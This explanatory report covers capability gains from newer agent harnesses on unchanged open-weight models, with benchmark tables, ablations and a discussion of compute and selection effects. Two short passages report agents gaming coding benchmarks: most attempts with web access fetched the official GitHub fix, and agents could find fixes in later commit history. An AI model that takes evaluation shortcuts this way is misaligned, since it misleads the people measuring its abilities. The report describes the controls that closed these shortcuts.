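# Capability gains from better agent harnesses on unchanged open-weight models

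## What is an agent harness, and when is a model unchanged?

An AI agent is a language model combined with software, called a harness or scaffold, that lets the model act on a computer. The harness contains the prompts, the tools the model can use, the loop that calls the model again after each action, and the rules for when to stop. A language model by itself only continues text, but with a harness it can open a file, run a test, read the error and try again.

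A model's abilities sit in its weights, the billions of numbers set by training, which stay the same until somebody trains the model further. Harnesses change constantly. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a count of more than two releases a day for the popular ones. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run, can be years older than its harness, because the developer cannot recall the weights after publishing them and anyone can put a newer harness around them. If the agent scores higher on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with automatic scoring) with a newer harness and the same weights, the rise is a harness-only gain. Researchers call the wider effort of getting a model to show the best performance its weights allow elicitation.

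### What the harness does at each step

*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), describes an agent as a pair, A = ⟨M, H⟩, of a model M and a harness H, and divides the harness into six parts. The observation interface turns raw material such as terminal output into text for the model. The context manager selects what the model sees and in what form. The control loop schedules steps and retries and decides when to stop. The action interface turns the model's output into real operations. A store keeps the history and the files, and another layer checks and limits the agent through tests, permissions and budgets.

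The agent acts through tool calls. A tool call is structured text in which the model names a tool, such as a command line, and supplies its arguments, such as the command to run. Guo and colleagues stress that the call is only a proposal, which the harness validates and then executes or refuses. Formats differ a good deal. Terminus 2, the reference harness of the benchmark Terminal-Bench, has no specialised tools. The model replies with a JSON object containing an analysis, a plan, commands and a "task complete" flag, and the harness types the commands into a terminal session (Pi, Lam and colleagues, *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026).

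Models read and write in tokens, which are short chunks of characters. Liu and Han measured about 3.8 characters per token in ordinary prose and 2.2 in raw shell output. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one call. The two Qwen models that Liu and Han ran on their own machines had a window of 131,000 tokens, which at those rates is roughly 500,000 characters of prose but only 290,000 of shell output. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness resends the whole history at every step, and the history grows until it no longer fits in the window. Context management is how a harness deals with this growth.

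Harnesses range from minimal ones to full products. mini-SWE-agent, the usual minimal harness, gives the model a single command-line tool. Its preamble, the instructions and tool definitions sent with every call, takes about 800 tokens. It trims each long output to 10,000 characters but never shortens the history, so an attempt ends if the history overflows the context window. The coding products Claude Code and OpenCode have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and their preambles take about 16,600 and 7,000 tokens respectively. Both also use automatic compaction, which condenses old history. In Liu and Han's runs on the Qwen models, both compacted at about 78,000 tokens.

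### One repair, step by step

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces a report of a real bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The function `kernS` should turn the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" into an algebraic expression, but it stops with an error because the code reads a variable called `kern` before giving it a value. The bug is small enough to follow from start to finish in the run below, which is invented and uses a minimal harness.

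The harness first sends the model its instructions, a description of the command-line tool, and the bug report. The model writes a sentence of reasoning and a tool call that searches the project for "def kernS". The harness runs the search inside a container, an isolated environment with the project already installed, and adds the resulting file name and line number to the history.

The harness sends everything again, with the latest call and its result added. The model makes a call to see the code after that line number, and the harness prints it. If the listing had been very long, the harness would have cut out the middle, and the model would have had to work from the two ends or make another call. The listing shows that the line `hit = kern in s` can run even when no earlier line has set `kern`.

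In its third reply, the model writes a command that edits the file so that this line runs only when `kern` has a value. A successful edit prints nothing, so the harness returns an empty output and a success code. A typo in the command would have produced an error message, which the harness would have returned so the model could fix the typo.

The model's fourth step is a Python command that evaluates the example from the report, and the harness returns `2*x/(x - 1)`. The model then signals that it has finished, and the harness ends the loop and leaves the changed files for grading.

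The grader runs tests that the agent never saw. One of them, which checks that `kernS` gives the right expression for the example, failed before the repair and must now pass. The others passed before and must still pass, which guards against a fix that breaks something else. In a product harness, the same repair would use search, read and edit tools, and the run could end differently at any of these steps even though the model is the same. The result could also depend on how the harness handles a reply that is cut off at the output limit. Claude Code prompts the model to continue, while OpenCode does not.

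### The benchmarks and their scores

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 such tasks, taken from resolved GitHub issues in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI had professional developers screen the original, larger benchmark for vague descriptions and unfair tests. Some evaluations use fewer tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now marks the benchmark "Flawed", covers 484, and Liu and Han kept 492. SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, has 1,865 problems, 731 of them public, whose reference solutions average 107 changed lines over about four files (Deng, Da and colleagues, *SWE-Bench Pro*, 2025). A later version, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), has 642 tasks.

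Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that an agent must carry out in a terminal, including compiling code, configuring systems, scientific computing and security work. Each task comes with a written instruction, a container and a test script.

In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives a compiled program and its documentation, but not the source code, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. There are 200 tasks, with a median of 770 hidden tests each. The benchmark reports both the share of tasks on which every test passes and the share of tests passed. At release in May 2026, none of nine models fully solved a single task, so the share of tests passed is the score that can show a difference between harnesses. Yang and colleagues warn that this score supports only relative comparisons, because one failed test can reveal a basic flaw in the program.

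*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is the only benchmark in this group that is not about programming. Its 466 questions are simple for people but require web browsing and other tools, and each has one correct answer. In 2023, human respondents got 92% right and GPT-4 with plugins got 15%. Most harness comparisons, including *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), use the public validation set of 165 questions.

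A pass rate is the number of tasks passed divided by the number scored. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), an agent that passed 21 of 36 Terminal-Bench tasks scored 58.3%. One more or one fewer pass would change that score by 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.1 points on all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and 0.2 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Liu and Han score attempts that hit a step or time limit as they would any other, usually as failures, but leave attempts destroyed by an infrastructure fault out of the denominator.

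How large a gain looks can depend on the unit. OpenAI noted that GPT-4, a closed model, scored 2.7% on a smaller version of SWE-bench with an early harness built on document retrieval, and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR. That is a gain of 25.6 percentage points, or a more than tenfold increase. A model that went from 60% to 85.6% would gain the same number of points, but its score would rise by only 43%. Points are the safer unit for comparing harnesses, because a relative gain on a score near zero can be very large and rest on only a few tasks.

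### When a model counts as unchanged

A gain is harness-only if both runs use identical weights. This rules out gains from fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, even when its purpose is to make a model work better in a particular harness. Pi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on terminal tasks and raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 3.4% to 27.4%, with Terminus 2 as the harness throughout. That 24-point gain came from changing the weights, and they named the resulting model Nemotron-Terminal-32B. Fine-tuning can also make a model perform worse in other harnesses. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on one harness's transcripts lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while the base models varied far less.

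A model's name is not enough to establish whether its weights are unchanged or whether they are open. Vendors that sell access to models through an API, an interface for sending requests to their servers, can replace the model behind a name. DeepSeek retired DeepSeek-V4-Flash during Liu and Han's study, and the old API name now leads to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Liu and Han treated the two as separate models; combining their results would have counted a model upgrade as a harness gain.

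Several of Alibaba's Qwen models with "Plus", "Max" or "Flash" in their names may be available only through an API, although Liu and Han could run Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.8-27B themselves. *Beyond the Model* (2026), a comparison of harnesses across model generations, relies on Qwen3.6-Max and Qwen3.7-Max, and Pi and colleagues list an earlier relative, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, among closed models. Results on API-only models can still be informative about harnesses, but they are not evidence about weights that anyone can download, and outsiders cannot check that the vendor served the same weights throughout. Such results need the label "API-only", or "status unclear" where nobody has confirmed that the weights can be downloaded.

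Even with identical weights, four settings can move a score without any improvement in the harness.

Reasoning effort governs how much reasoning text a model generates before it answers. Liu and Han switched this thinking off for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The pass rate fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent. It rose by 2 points in Claude Code and 3 in OpenCode, but these changes are too small to distinguish from chance on so few tasks. A study that compared one harness with thinking on and another with it off could not separate the effect of the harness from the effect of thinking. This can happen through default settings. A Claude Code release from September 2025 leaves extended thinking off by default, and with the closed model Claude Opus 5 its median output per task was about a quarter of what a release from a year later produced.

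Step limits differ widely between studies. Deng and colleagues stopped agents after 50 turns, Liu and Han after 300 steps, and Yang and colleagues after 1,000 steps or six hours. A tight limit puts a harness that works in many small steps at a disadvantage.

The number of attempts can matter more than the weights or the harness. Pass@1 gives the agent one try at each task. Pass@N, as *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025) defines it, counts a task as solved if at least one of N independent tries is correct. A real user has no answer key, so they couldn't directly pick out the correct try. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek's own harness scored 88.9% on 45 SWE-bench tasks as a best of four and 70.6% as the mean of the four, with the same weights and harness. The main SWE-bench leaderboard mixes simple loops with systems that make several attempts and review them, so its maintainers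 keep a separate comparison of models that have only a command line.

Numerical precision is the number of bits used to store each weight. People who run large models on modest hardware often round the weights to fewer bits, which can change the model's answers. Liu and Han used the 16-bit format bfloat16 throughout, so their study does not measure this effect.

Whether a default such as thinking on or off belongs to the harness is partly a matter of definition. Liu and Han counted almost all shipped settings as part of the harness and standardized only the step cap, the compaction point and network access. Standardizing network access was justified because, in early runs with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts fetched the official fix from GitHub. Under any definition, a comparison has to list these settings, because a user could change most of them in the old harness and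 get part of the gain without switching.

### Three kinds of evidence

Some studies run successive harnesses on one frozen model. Ben Sghaier and colleagues, whose work Liu and Han cite, did this with 35 consecutive releases of a single harness. This design measures change over time, so it is the most directly relevant to what a released model may be able to do later. Comparisons can mislead when the old and new scores come from different publications, because the task set, the step limit or the number of attempts may have changed along with the harness. For instance, Epoch AI significantly upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The difference between a model's scores from before and after that date shows the effect of the harness only if everything else stayed the same.

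A harness swap compares harnesses of the same date on the same model and tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* does this for three open-weight models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, running each at its highest thinking setting in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) runs Kimi K3 in five harnesses at equal reasoning effort. Swaps are the easiest comparison to control, but they measure how much existing harnesses differ, not whether harnesses have improved. A large difference may only mean that one harness was badly connected to the benchmark. For example, several of the five harnesses started SWE-bench tasks in the wrong Python environment, which led to import errors and repeated retries.

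The remaining evidence comes from automated search. A program, usually with a language model proposing the edits, repeatedly changes the harness, runs it on a set of tasks and keeps what scores better. With many candidates, some will do well on those particular tasks by luck, so the winning score is partly a result of selection. Testing the winner on tasks held back from the search corrects for this. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* divides the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks into 36 for development and 53 for the final test, and only the score on the 53 is fair evidence of a gain. The paper uses GPT-5.5, which is a closed model.

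Published tallies often pool these designs. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that every benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness, and they collect harness-only changes in a single table. In one row, Claude Opus 4.5 gains 9.5 points on SWE-bench Pro from swapping a standardised harness for Claude Code. In another, GPT-5.4 gains 7.3 points on Terminal-Bench 2 after an automated search. All the models named in the table are closed, and several rows list only "fixed model", so a reader cannot tell whether those models' weights can be downloaded.

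## How much did the harnesses of 2024 and 2025 add to open models?

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best published method on SWE-bench in early 2024 solved 3.8% of the benchmark's 2,294 tasks. A search program picked the files that best matched the bug report, and the model wrote a patch from them in a single reply, without an agent. Over the next year and a half, researchers published harnesses that did far better with unchanged weights. The first of these papers gave scores almost only for closed models. Scores for open models came later, mostly from papers in which the agent explores many possible solutions to each task, so they reflect both a better harness and extra computation.

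### SWE-agent and the agent-computer interface

Yang and colleagues began with an agent that types commands into an ordinary Linux shell. It had particular trouble with editing, because the shell has no simple command for changing a few lines in the middle of a file and gives no feedback on a bad edit. In May 2024 they released SWE-agent, a harness that puts a small set of special commands, which they call an agent-computer interface, between the model and the shell. The model can still use normal shell commands.

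A repair in SWE-agent usually starts with a search. One command looks for file names, and two others look for text inside a file or a folder. If a search finds more than 50 matches, the harness shows none of them and suggests a narrower query.

The model then opens a file in a viewer, which shows up to 100 numbered lines at a time, along with the file's path and the number of lines above and below the window. The model can scroll or jump to a line.

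To change the code, the model gives the edit command the first and last lines to replace, along with the new text. A linter, a program that detects errors such as a missing bracket, then checks the result. If it finds a serious error, the harness discards the edit, shows the model what went wrong and prompts it to try again. Otherwise, the viewer immediately displays the new text. The harness also shortens the history by reducing all but the last five outputs to one line each, and its opening prompt includes a demonstration of a solved task.

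Yang and colleagues tested the parts of their SWE-agent harness on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 self-contained bug fixes. When both setups included a demonstration, GPT-4 Turbo, a closed model, solved 18.0% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 11.0% in a plain shell, a gain of 7 points, or 21 tasks. When neither did, the gain was 9 points. The paper also reports a gain of 10.7 points, but that comes from comparing SWE-agent with a demonstration to a shell without one, which scored 7.3%.

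They then removed or altered one part of SWE-agent at a time:

| Change to SWE-agent | Score on SWE-bench Lite | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | |
| No edit command | 10.3% | −7.7 |
| Search results shown one by one | 12.0% | −6.0 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% | −5.3 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% | −3.7 |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| Full history kept | 15.0% | −3.0 |
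| No special search commands | 15.7% | −2.3 |
| No demonstration | 16.3% | −1.7 |

The agent scored lower with the worst search tool, which showed results one at a time, than with no search tool. It tended to look at every match, and sometimes used up its budget or its context window before it had fixed anything. The smallest differences in the table are weak evidence, since 1.7 points is only five tasks. Yang and colleagues also found that the average score varied little over six runs, though the outcome on individual tasks could change considerably.

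Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent with the first experimental demonstration that interface design matters for a fixed model, but it did not show this for open models. Yang and colleagues, who developed SWE-agent, tried Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, called their performance "subpar" and gave no scores. One obstacle was Llama 3's context window of about 8,000 tokens, against 128,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. The team had also designed the interface for GPT-4 Turbo, comparing settings to choose the viewer size and the treatment of old outputs, so another model might have needed a different interface.

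### Agentless and OpenHands

Agentless, a July 2024 harness by Xia, Deng and colleagues, runs a fixed series of prompts. The model answers each prompt but doesn't choose the next step.

Agentless first shows the model the project's folder tree, prompts it to pick out suspicious files, and adds files found by a text-similarity search. For the top three files, it shows only the headings of classes and functions, and the model picks the relevant ones. The model then sees that code in full and names the places to edit. Agentless runs this last step four times and has the model write ten patches for each of the four answers, or 40 per task.

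In the last stage, Agentless chooses one patch to submit. It runs the project's existing tests and keeps the patches that break the fewest. It also has the model write a test that reproduces the reported bug, and keeps the patches that make this test pass. It then submits the most common patch among those left.

OpenHands, formerly OpenDevin, gives the model more freedom. Its agent acts by writing code (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024, *OpenHands*). At each step it can run shell commands or Python in a container, or control a web browser. The team adds a special tool only if the model could not readily write the code itself or the tool has to call another model. File editing met this test, and OpenHands adapted its editing tools from SWE-agent and the coding assistant Aider. The same agent, with the same system prompt, also ran on web browsing and question answering tasks.

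On SWE-bench Lite with the closed model GPT-4o, SWE-agent solved 18.3%, OpenHands 22.0% and Agentless 32.0%. Agentless was the cheapest, at an average of $0.70 per task, against $1.72 for OpenHands and $2.53 for SWE-agent. The 14-point gap between SWE-agent and Agentless is twice what SWE-agent had gained over the plain shell. But Agentless chose from 40 patches, while the other two worked towards a single one. When Xia and colleagues cut the number to one patch for each of the four sets of edit locations, Agentless solved 26.7%, so the larger sample added about 5 points.

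The first published SWE-bench results for OpenHands also used only closed models. OpenHands scored 26.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 22.0% with GPT-4o and about 7% with GPT-4o mini.

### Open models and search

*SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, October 2024) tested three open models in a baseline harness and then in the same harness with search added. The baseline was adapted from Moatless, an open-source coding agent that originally made the model work through stages in a set order. The adapted version let the model run tests and return to an earlier kind of step after planning. These changes raised GPT-4o's score from 24.3% to 25.7%.

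SWE-Search then lets the agent go back and try another route. It saves the state of the code after each step, so that the steps form a tree in which every branch is a different way of continuing. A second prompt to the model scores each new state and explains the score in words. The harness then decides where to continue by a formula that rates each action *a* available in a state *s*:

UCT(s, a) = V(s, a) + C·√(ln N(s) / N(s, a)) + α·e^(−β(d−1)) − γ·√d

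V is the estimated value of the action, N(s) the number of visits to the state, N(s, a) the number of times the search has taken that action, and d the depth in the tree. C, α, β and γ are constants. The square root in the second term is large for rarely taken actions, so the search also explores promising branches it has neglected. The third term rewards exploration near the start of the task, and the last discourages very deep branches. The search stops after at most 100 rounds. If several finished solutions remain, copies of the model debate up to five of them, and a judge picks one.

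In one example with Qwen2.5-72B, the agent edited SymPy, ran some tests that passed, and stopped. The response to the scoring prompt listed cases that those tests had missed and gave the solution a low value. The agent returned to the earlier state with this feedback, wrote new tests, which failed, and fixed the remaining fault. The baseline does not review and retry solutions in this way.

The gains on SWE-bench Lite were similar for open and closed models:

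| Model | Baseline | With search | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (open) | 18.0% | 24.7% | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 (open) | 16.3% | 21.0% | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (open) | 13.6% | 17.7% | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 25.7% | 31.0% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4o mini (closed) | 13.0% | 17.0% | 4.0 |

For the open models, these gains are 12 to 20 more tasks solved out of 300. Qwen2.5-72B with search solved one more task than GPT-4o did in the original Moatless. The Llama row is uncertain because another table in the same paper lists that model's score with search as 21.0%, which would make the gain 7.4 points. The paper's headline figure is an average relative improvement of 23%, calculated by dividing each gain by the higher score. The usual method, dividing by the baseline, gives about 30%.

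*SE-Agent* (August 2025) reports much larger gains on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Its harness runs on top of SWE-agent and works with whole attempts instead of single steps. The model makes five attempts, each following a different plan, then criticises and revises them, which brings the pool to about ten. After that it combines parts of different attempts, or uses what worked in one to guide another, and cleans up the results. Without using the hidden tests, the harness submits the attempt that scores highest on a formula that rewards signs of completion, sound reasoning and efficiency. Signs of completion include a non-empty patch and a run of reasonable length, and a language model also judges the quality of the solution.

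Qwen2.5-72B scored 18.8% in SWE-agent and 38.8% in SE-Agent, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 15.4% and 32.6%. These gains of 20.0 and 17.2 points are similar to those of the closed models GPT-4o (18.0 points) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (20.6 points).

### One frozen model in three harnesses

The best-documented single case is DeepSeek-V3-0324, the March 2025 edition of an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The SE-Agent team ran it on its own machines in all three harnesses, on the same 500 tasks:

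| Harness | First published | How it arrives at an answer | Pass@1 | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | May 2024 | One attempt | 31.6% | 35.8% |
| SWE-Search | October 2024 | Tree search, then a choice among solutions | 39.4% | 41.8% |
| SE-Agent | August 2025 | About ten attempts, revised and combined, then a choice | 54.8% | 58.4% |

The Pass@1 score rises by 23.2 points from the first row to the last, which is 116 more tasks solved by the same weights. Pass@1 has a looser meaning here than "one try", because SE-Agent makes about ten attempts before submitting one answer.

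The table dates each harness by its first publication. Two of the three are older than DeepSeek-V3-0324, so the rows do not show how the model's performance changed after its release. Only SE-Agent is newer, and it scored 15.4 points higher than SWE-Search, the better of the other two. The team that ran the comparison also built SE-Agent, so it had more reason to tune that harness carefully than the others.

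Xia and colleagues list SWE-agent with GPT-4o at 23.2% on SWE-bench Verified, and the SE-Agent team measured 22.4% for the same pair, a difference of four tasks. SE-Agent's baseline was therefore fair to SWE-agent, but it was low for a harness of its time. In the same list, AutoCodeRover-v2, an agent with special commands for looking up classes and methods, reached 38.4% with GPT-4o. SE-Agent reached 40.4% with that model a year later, so most of its 18-point gain over SWE-agent was already available from another harness in 2024. *SE-Agent* does not include AutoCodeRover in its comparison, so the same could be true of DeepSeek-V3-0324.

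The gain over a stronger baseline may well be smaller. With the closed model Claude Sonnet 4, SE-Agent raised the score by 13.4 points, from 66.6% with a newer version of SWE-agent to 80.0%. Both the model and the baseline are different in this case, so it doesn't show which one made the gain smaller.

### How much of the gain is extra computation?

If an agent solves a task 30% of the time, the chance that five independent attempts all fail is 0.7⁵, or 0.168. At least one attempt therefore succeeds 83% of the time, so by this arithmetic repetition alone could make a weak model perform like a strong one.

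Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks are easy for a model and others are beyond it. Suppose an agent always solves 24% of a benchmark's tasks, solves another 12% half the time and never solves the rest. Its average score is again 30%. After five attempts it has solved nearly all of the 12% at least once, but that raises the share of tasks solved to only 36%. DeepSeek-V3-0324 in SWE-agent looks similar, going from 31.6% with one attempt to 35.8% with five. Independent attempts with the same average would have reached 85%.

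The agent also has to pick the right attempt without seeing the hidden tests. If it picks at random, it gets its average score, 30% in either example, however many attempts it made. A real selector falls between that and the full Pass@5 score, which the agent would get if it always picked correctly. For Agentless with GPT-4o, the 40 patches included a correct one for 42.0% of the tasks, but the submitted patch was correct for 32.0%. Submitting the most common patch, without using tests, gave 25.7%.

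Improving selection is difficult because the tests the model writes are often wrong. Agentless produced a test that reproduced the bug for 213 of the 300 tasks, but the official fix passed only 94 of these tests. Using the tests still raised the score from 27.0% to 32.0%. In SWE-Search, when there was a correct solution, the scoring prompt found it 73% of the time, and the debate raised this to 84%.

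More attempts eventually stop helping. Agentless levelled off at around 40 patches because its final vote favours the most common patch, so a few correct patches generated late do not change the result. SE-Agent came close to its best score with ten attempts, but SWE-Search kept solving more tasks as the number of search rounds rose, up to the limit of 100.

How much of SE-Agent's lead comes from extra computation depends on what counts as a fair baseline. With five plain attempts and a perfect selector, SWE-agent closes 4.2 points of the 23.2-point gap on DeepSeek-V3-0324. This suggests that SE-Agent's extra attempts help mainly because it revises and combines them. The SE-Agent paper makes the same argument, on the grounds that repeated attempts by ordinary agents tend to be nearly identical. For one scikit-learn bug, every attempt by the ordinary agents changed the file where the error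 appeared, but SE-Agent found the cause in another file.

The weak point in this argument is the small gap between Pass@1 and Pass@5. In *When Agents Fail*, DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 18 points between the mean and the best of four runs, though on only 45 tasks and in another harness. If DeepSeek-V3-0324 had varied as much in SWE-agent, its best of five would have been near 50%, and repeated runs with a perfect selector would account for most of SE-Agent's lead.

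None of these papers clearly reports an equal-budget test on an open model. Antoniades and colleagues compare a baseline that follows one path with a search of up to 100 rounds, and they present the use of more computation as an advantage of the method. *SE-Agent* compares the three harnesses under the same maximum API cost and reports that its own harness stays ahead. But the result appears in a chart, and the text beside it gives neither the size of the lead nor the model. The team ran its open models locally, so the limit on API cost suggests that this test used a closed model.

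A shared spending limit also doesn't ensure equal spending, because SWE-agent stops once it submits a solution. Yang and colleagues found that 93% of the tasks it solved with GPT-4 Turbo ended before the $4 limit, and they doubted that a higher limit would help much. An equal-budget test would run SWE-agent repeatedly until it had used as much computation as SE-Agent, then apply SE-Agent's selector to the results. *SE-Agent* comes closest to this with trials that switched off parts of the harness, all of which lowered the score. In the trial without revision, the attempts were similar.

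## How far apart do today's harnesses put the same open model?

In 2026, several research groups ran different harnesses on the same models and tasks. In the study with the widest gaps, one open-weight model solved 63 of 100 tasks in its best harness and 19 in its worst. Three harnesses solved within one task of each other in the study with the narrowest gaps. The gap depends heavily on which harnesses the researchers picked, and on whether the model's training suited the harnesses' tools.

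### Gaps of 10 to 44 points

In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) tested seven general-purpose harnesses on coding. Harnesses of this kind, such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, also handle office tools, web browsing and other work. The team ran each pairing of harness and model three times on 350 GitHub issues, which cover eight groups of programming languages. Every attempt had the same task prompt, a one-hour time limit and, where the harness supported one, a cap of 300 turns. The team blocked internet access except for calls to the model, and deleted later commits from the project histories because agents could find the official fix there. In a check with OpenClaw, that deletion alone lowered the score of Kimi 2.6 by 5 points and of Qwen 3.6-flash by 2.

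| Harness | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% | 62.8% | 81.7% |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% | 60.9% | 79.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7% | 58.3% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1% | 56.8% | 76.5% |
| nanobot | 68.7% | 52.5% | 79.6% |
| Meta-Harness | 65.7% | 45.1% | 74.9% |
| GenericAgent | 62.9% | 38.5% | 71.5% |
| Best minus worst (points) | 10.2 | 24.3 | 10.2 |

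An earlier version of the paper, with five harnesses, reported a largest gap of 27.4 points. The scores of eleven different models run in OpenClaw spanned 29.4 points, so with Qwen 3.6-flash, the choice of harness mattered almost as much as the choice among those eleven models.

GenericAgent came last with all three models, and Meta-Harness is a version of GenericAgent that an automated search modified using the same 350 tasks. Without these two, the gaps shrink to 4.4, 10.3 and 5.6 points. GenericAgent is by far the cheapest of the seven. A full run with GLM 5.1 cost $86, against $389 for Hermes Agent, so GenericAgent may score lower partly because it sends the model less text.

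It is unclear whether Qwen 3.6-flash, the model with the widest gap, is open. The name refers to an API product, but the paper cites the announcement of the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B for it. The team accessed all three models through remote servers.

In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) avoided this problem by running three small open-weight models on their own graphics processor. They paired each model with six coding harnesses and gave every pairing one attempt at each of the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each attempt was limited to 262,144 generated tokens in total, and each harness had its own further limits.

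| Harness | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 63 | 42 | 54 |
| OpenCode | 61 | 51 | 44 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 57 | 49 | 22 |
| SWE-agent | 22 | 51 | 31 |
| Agentless | 39 | 23 | 17 |
| AutoCodeRover | 19 | 28 | 27 |
| Best minus worst | 44 | 28 | 37 |

The two lowest rows understate what those harnesses can do, because Zhao and her co-authors switched off the regression tests in AutoCodeRover and had Agentless write one untested patch instead of choosing from 40. The other four rows still differ by as much as 41 tasks for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 32 for Devstral Small. The order of the harnesses also changes with the model. SWE-agent ties for first place with GLM-4.7-Flash but solves barely a third as many tasks as OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder-Next.

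For each model, the six harnesses together solved 10 to 16 more tasks than the best one alone. This need not mean that the harnesses have complementary strengths, since six attempts in the same harness would also have solved more tasks than one.

Outside coding, *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven harnesses on practical work such as cleaning sales data or collecting job applicants' documents. It ran ten models once on each of 274 general tasks, with a limit of 150 turns. Three of the models are OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 models. GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Kimi K3, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B have open weights, and it is unclear whether GLM-5.3-Flash does.

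Scores in Harness-Bench are not pass rates. Each task has several parts, and the agent's score is

Q = g · Σ wⱼxⱼ

where xⱼ is 1 if part j passes all its checks and 0 otherwise, and the weights wⱼ add up to 1. The factor g is 0 if the agent did something forbidden, such as disclosing sensitive data, and 1 if it did not. An agent that cleans the data correctly but leaves the report incomplete might score 0.79. The benchmark also counts how often an agent gets full credit.

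| Model | Best harness | Worst harness | Gap in mean score (points) | Gap in full-credit rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | OpenCode, 70.3 | Nanobot, 61.8 | 8.5 | 13.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Goose, 69.9 | Codex, 64.8 | 5.1 | 13.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Codex, 69.5 | OpenClaw, 64.3 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Codex, 68.3 | Nanobot, 60.9 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| Kimi K3 | OpenCode, 69.5 | Claude Code, 60.0 | 9.5 | 7.7 |
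| Gemma-4-31B | Hermes, 59.6 | Nanobot, 52.2 | 7.4 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | OpenCode, 65.1 | Goose, 25.9 | 39.2 | 16.1 |

For six of the seven models, mean scores differ by no more than 10 points across harnesses. Averaged over all models and tasks, the seven harnesses range from 59.7 for Nanobot to 66.3 for OpenCode. The gaps are wider on a separate set of 26 tasks with images and other media, where Kimi K3 scored 28.1 in Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw, but a single attempt at 26 tasks is weak evidence.

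### Lost answers and missing tools

Some of the largest differences come from faults in the connection between a harness and a benchmark. Zheng and colleagues measured one with GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw. SWE-bench grades a patch, which lists the changed lines in a strict format. In the minimal version of the connection, which the team calls the bare adapter, the model had to write the patch itself. A wrong line number or a missing line break is enough to spoil a patch, and the grader could not apply the patch on 69.1% of the tasks. The agent scored 19.3%.

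With the full adapter, the model edits the project's files and the benchmark's own software identifies the changes. Fewer than 1.5% of patches failed to apply, and the score rose to 71.2%. Both figures are averages of three runs on all 350 tasks.

The bare adapter scored low mostly because it failed to turn the model's answers into usable patches. It produced a usable patch for about 108 tasks, and about 68 of those patches (63%) were correct. That rate is not far below the full adapter's score, although those tasks may have been easier than average. The 52-point rise counts as a harness-only gain, but most of it came from delivering fixes that the model could already write. A later release that repaired such a fault would appear to show rapid progress in harness design.

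One way to detect this is to record whether each attempt ended normally with something to grade, right or wrong. *When Agents Fail* calls the share of such attempts the valid completion rate. The study ran four harnesses on six benchmarks with four repetitions and found that the harness with the most valid completions did not always score best with the same model. Low scores can therefore also come from attempts that end normally with a wrong answer.

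A harness can also lack the tools that a model learned to use in training. Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, lists two open-weight models whose developers, using their own harnesses, reported much higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than the public leaderboard, which uses mini-SWE-agent. OpenAI reported 62.4% for gpt-oss-120b, against 26% on the leaderboard, a gap of 182 of the 500 tasks. Mistral reported 68.0% for Devstral Small 2, against 56.4% on the leaderboard.

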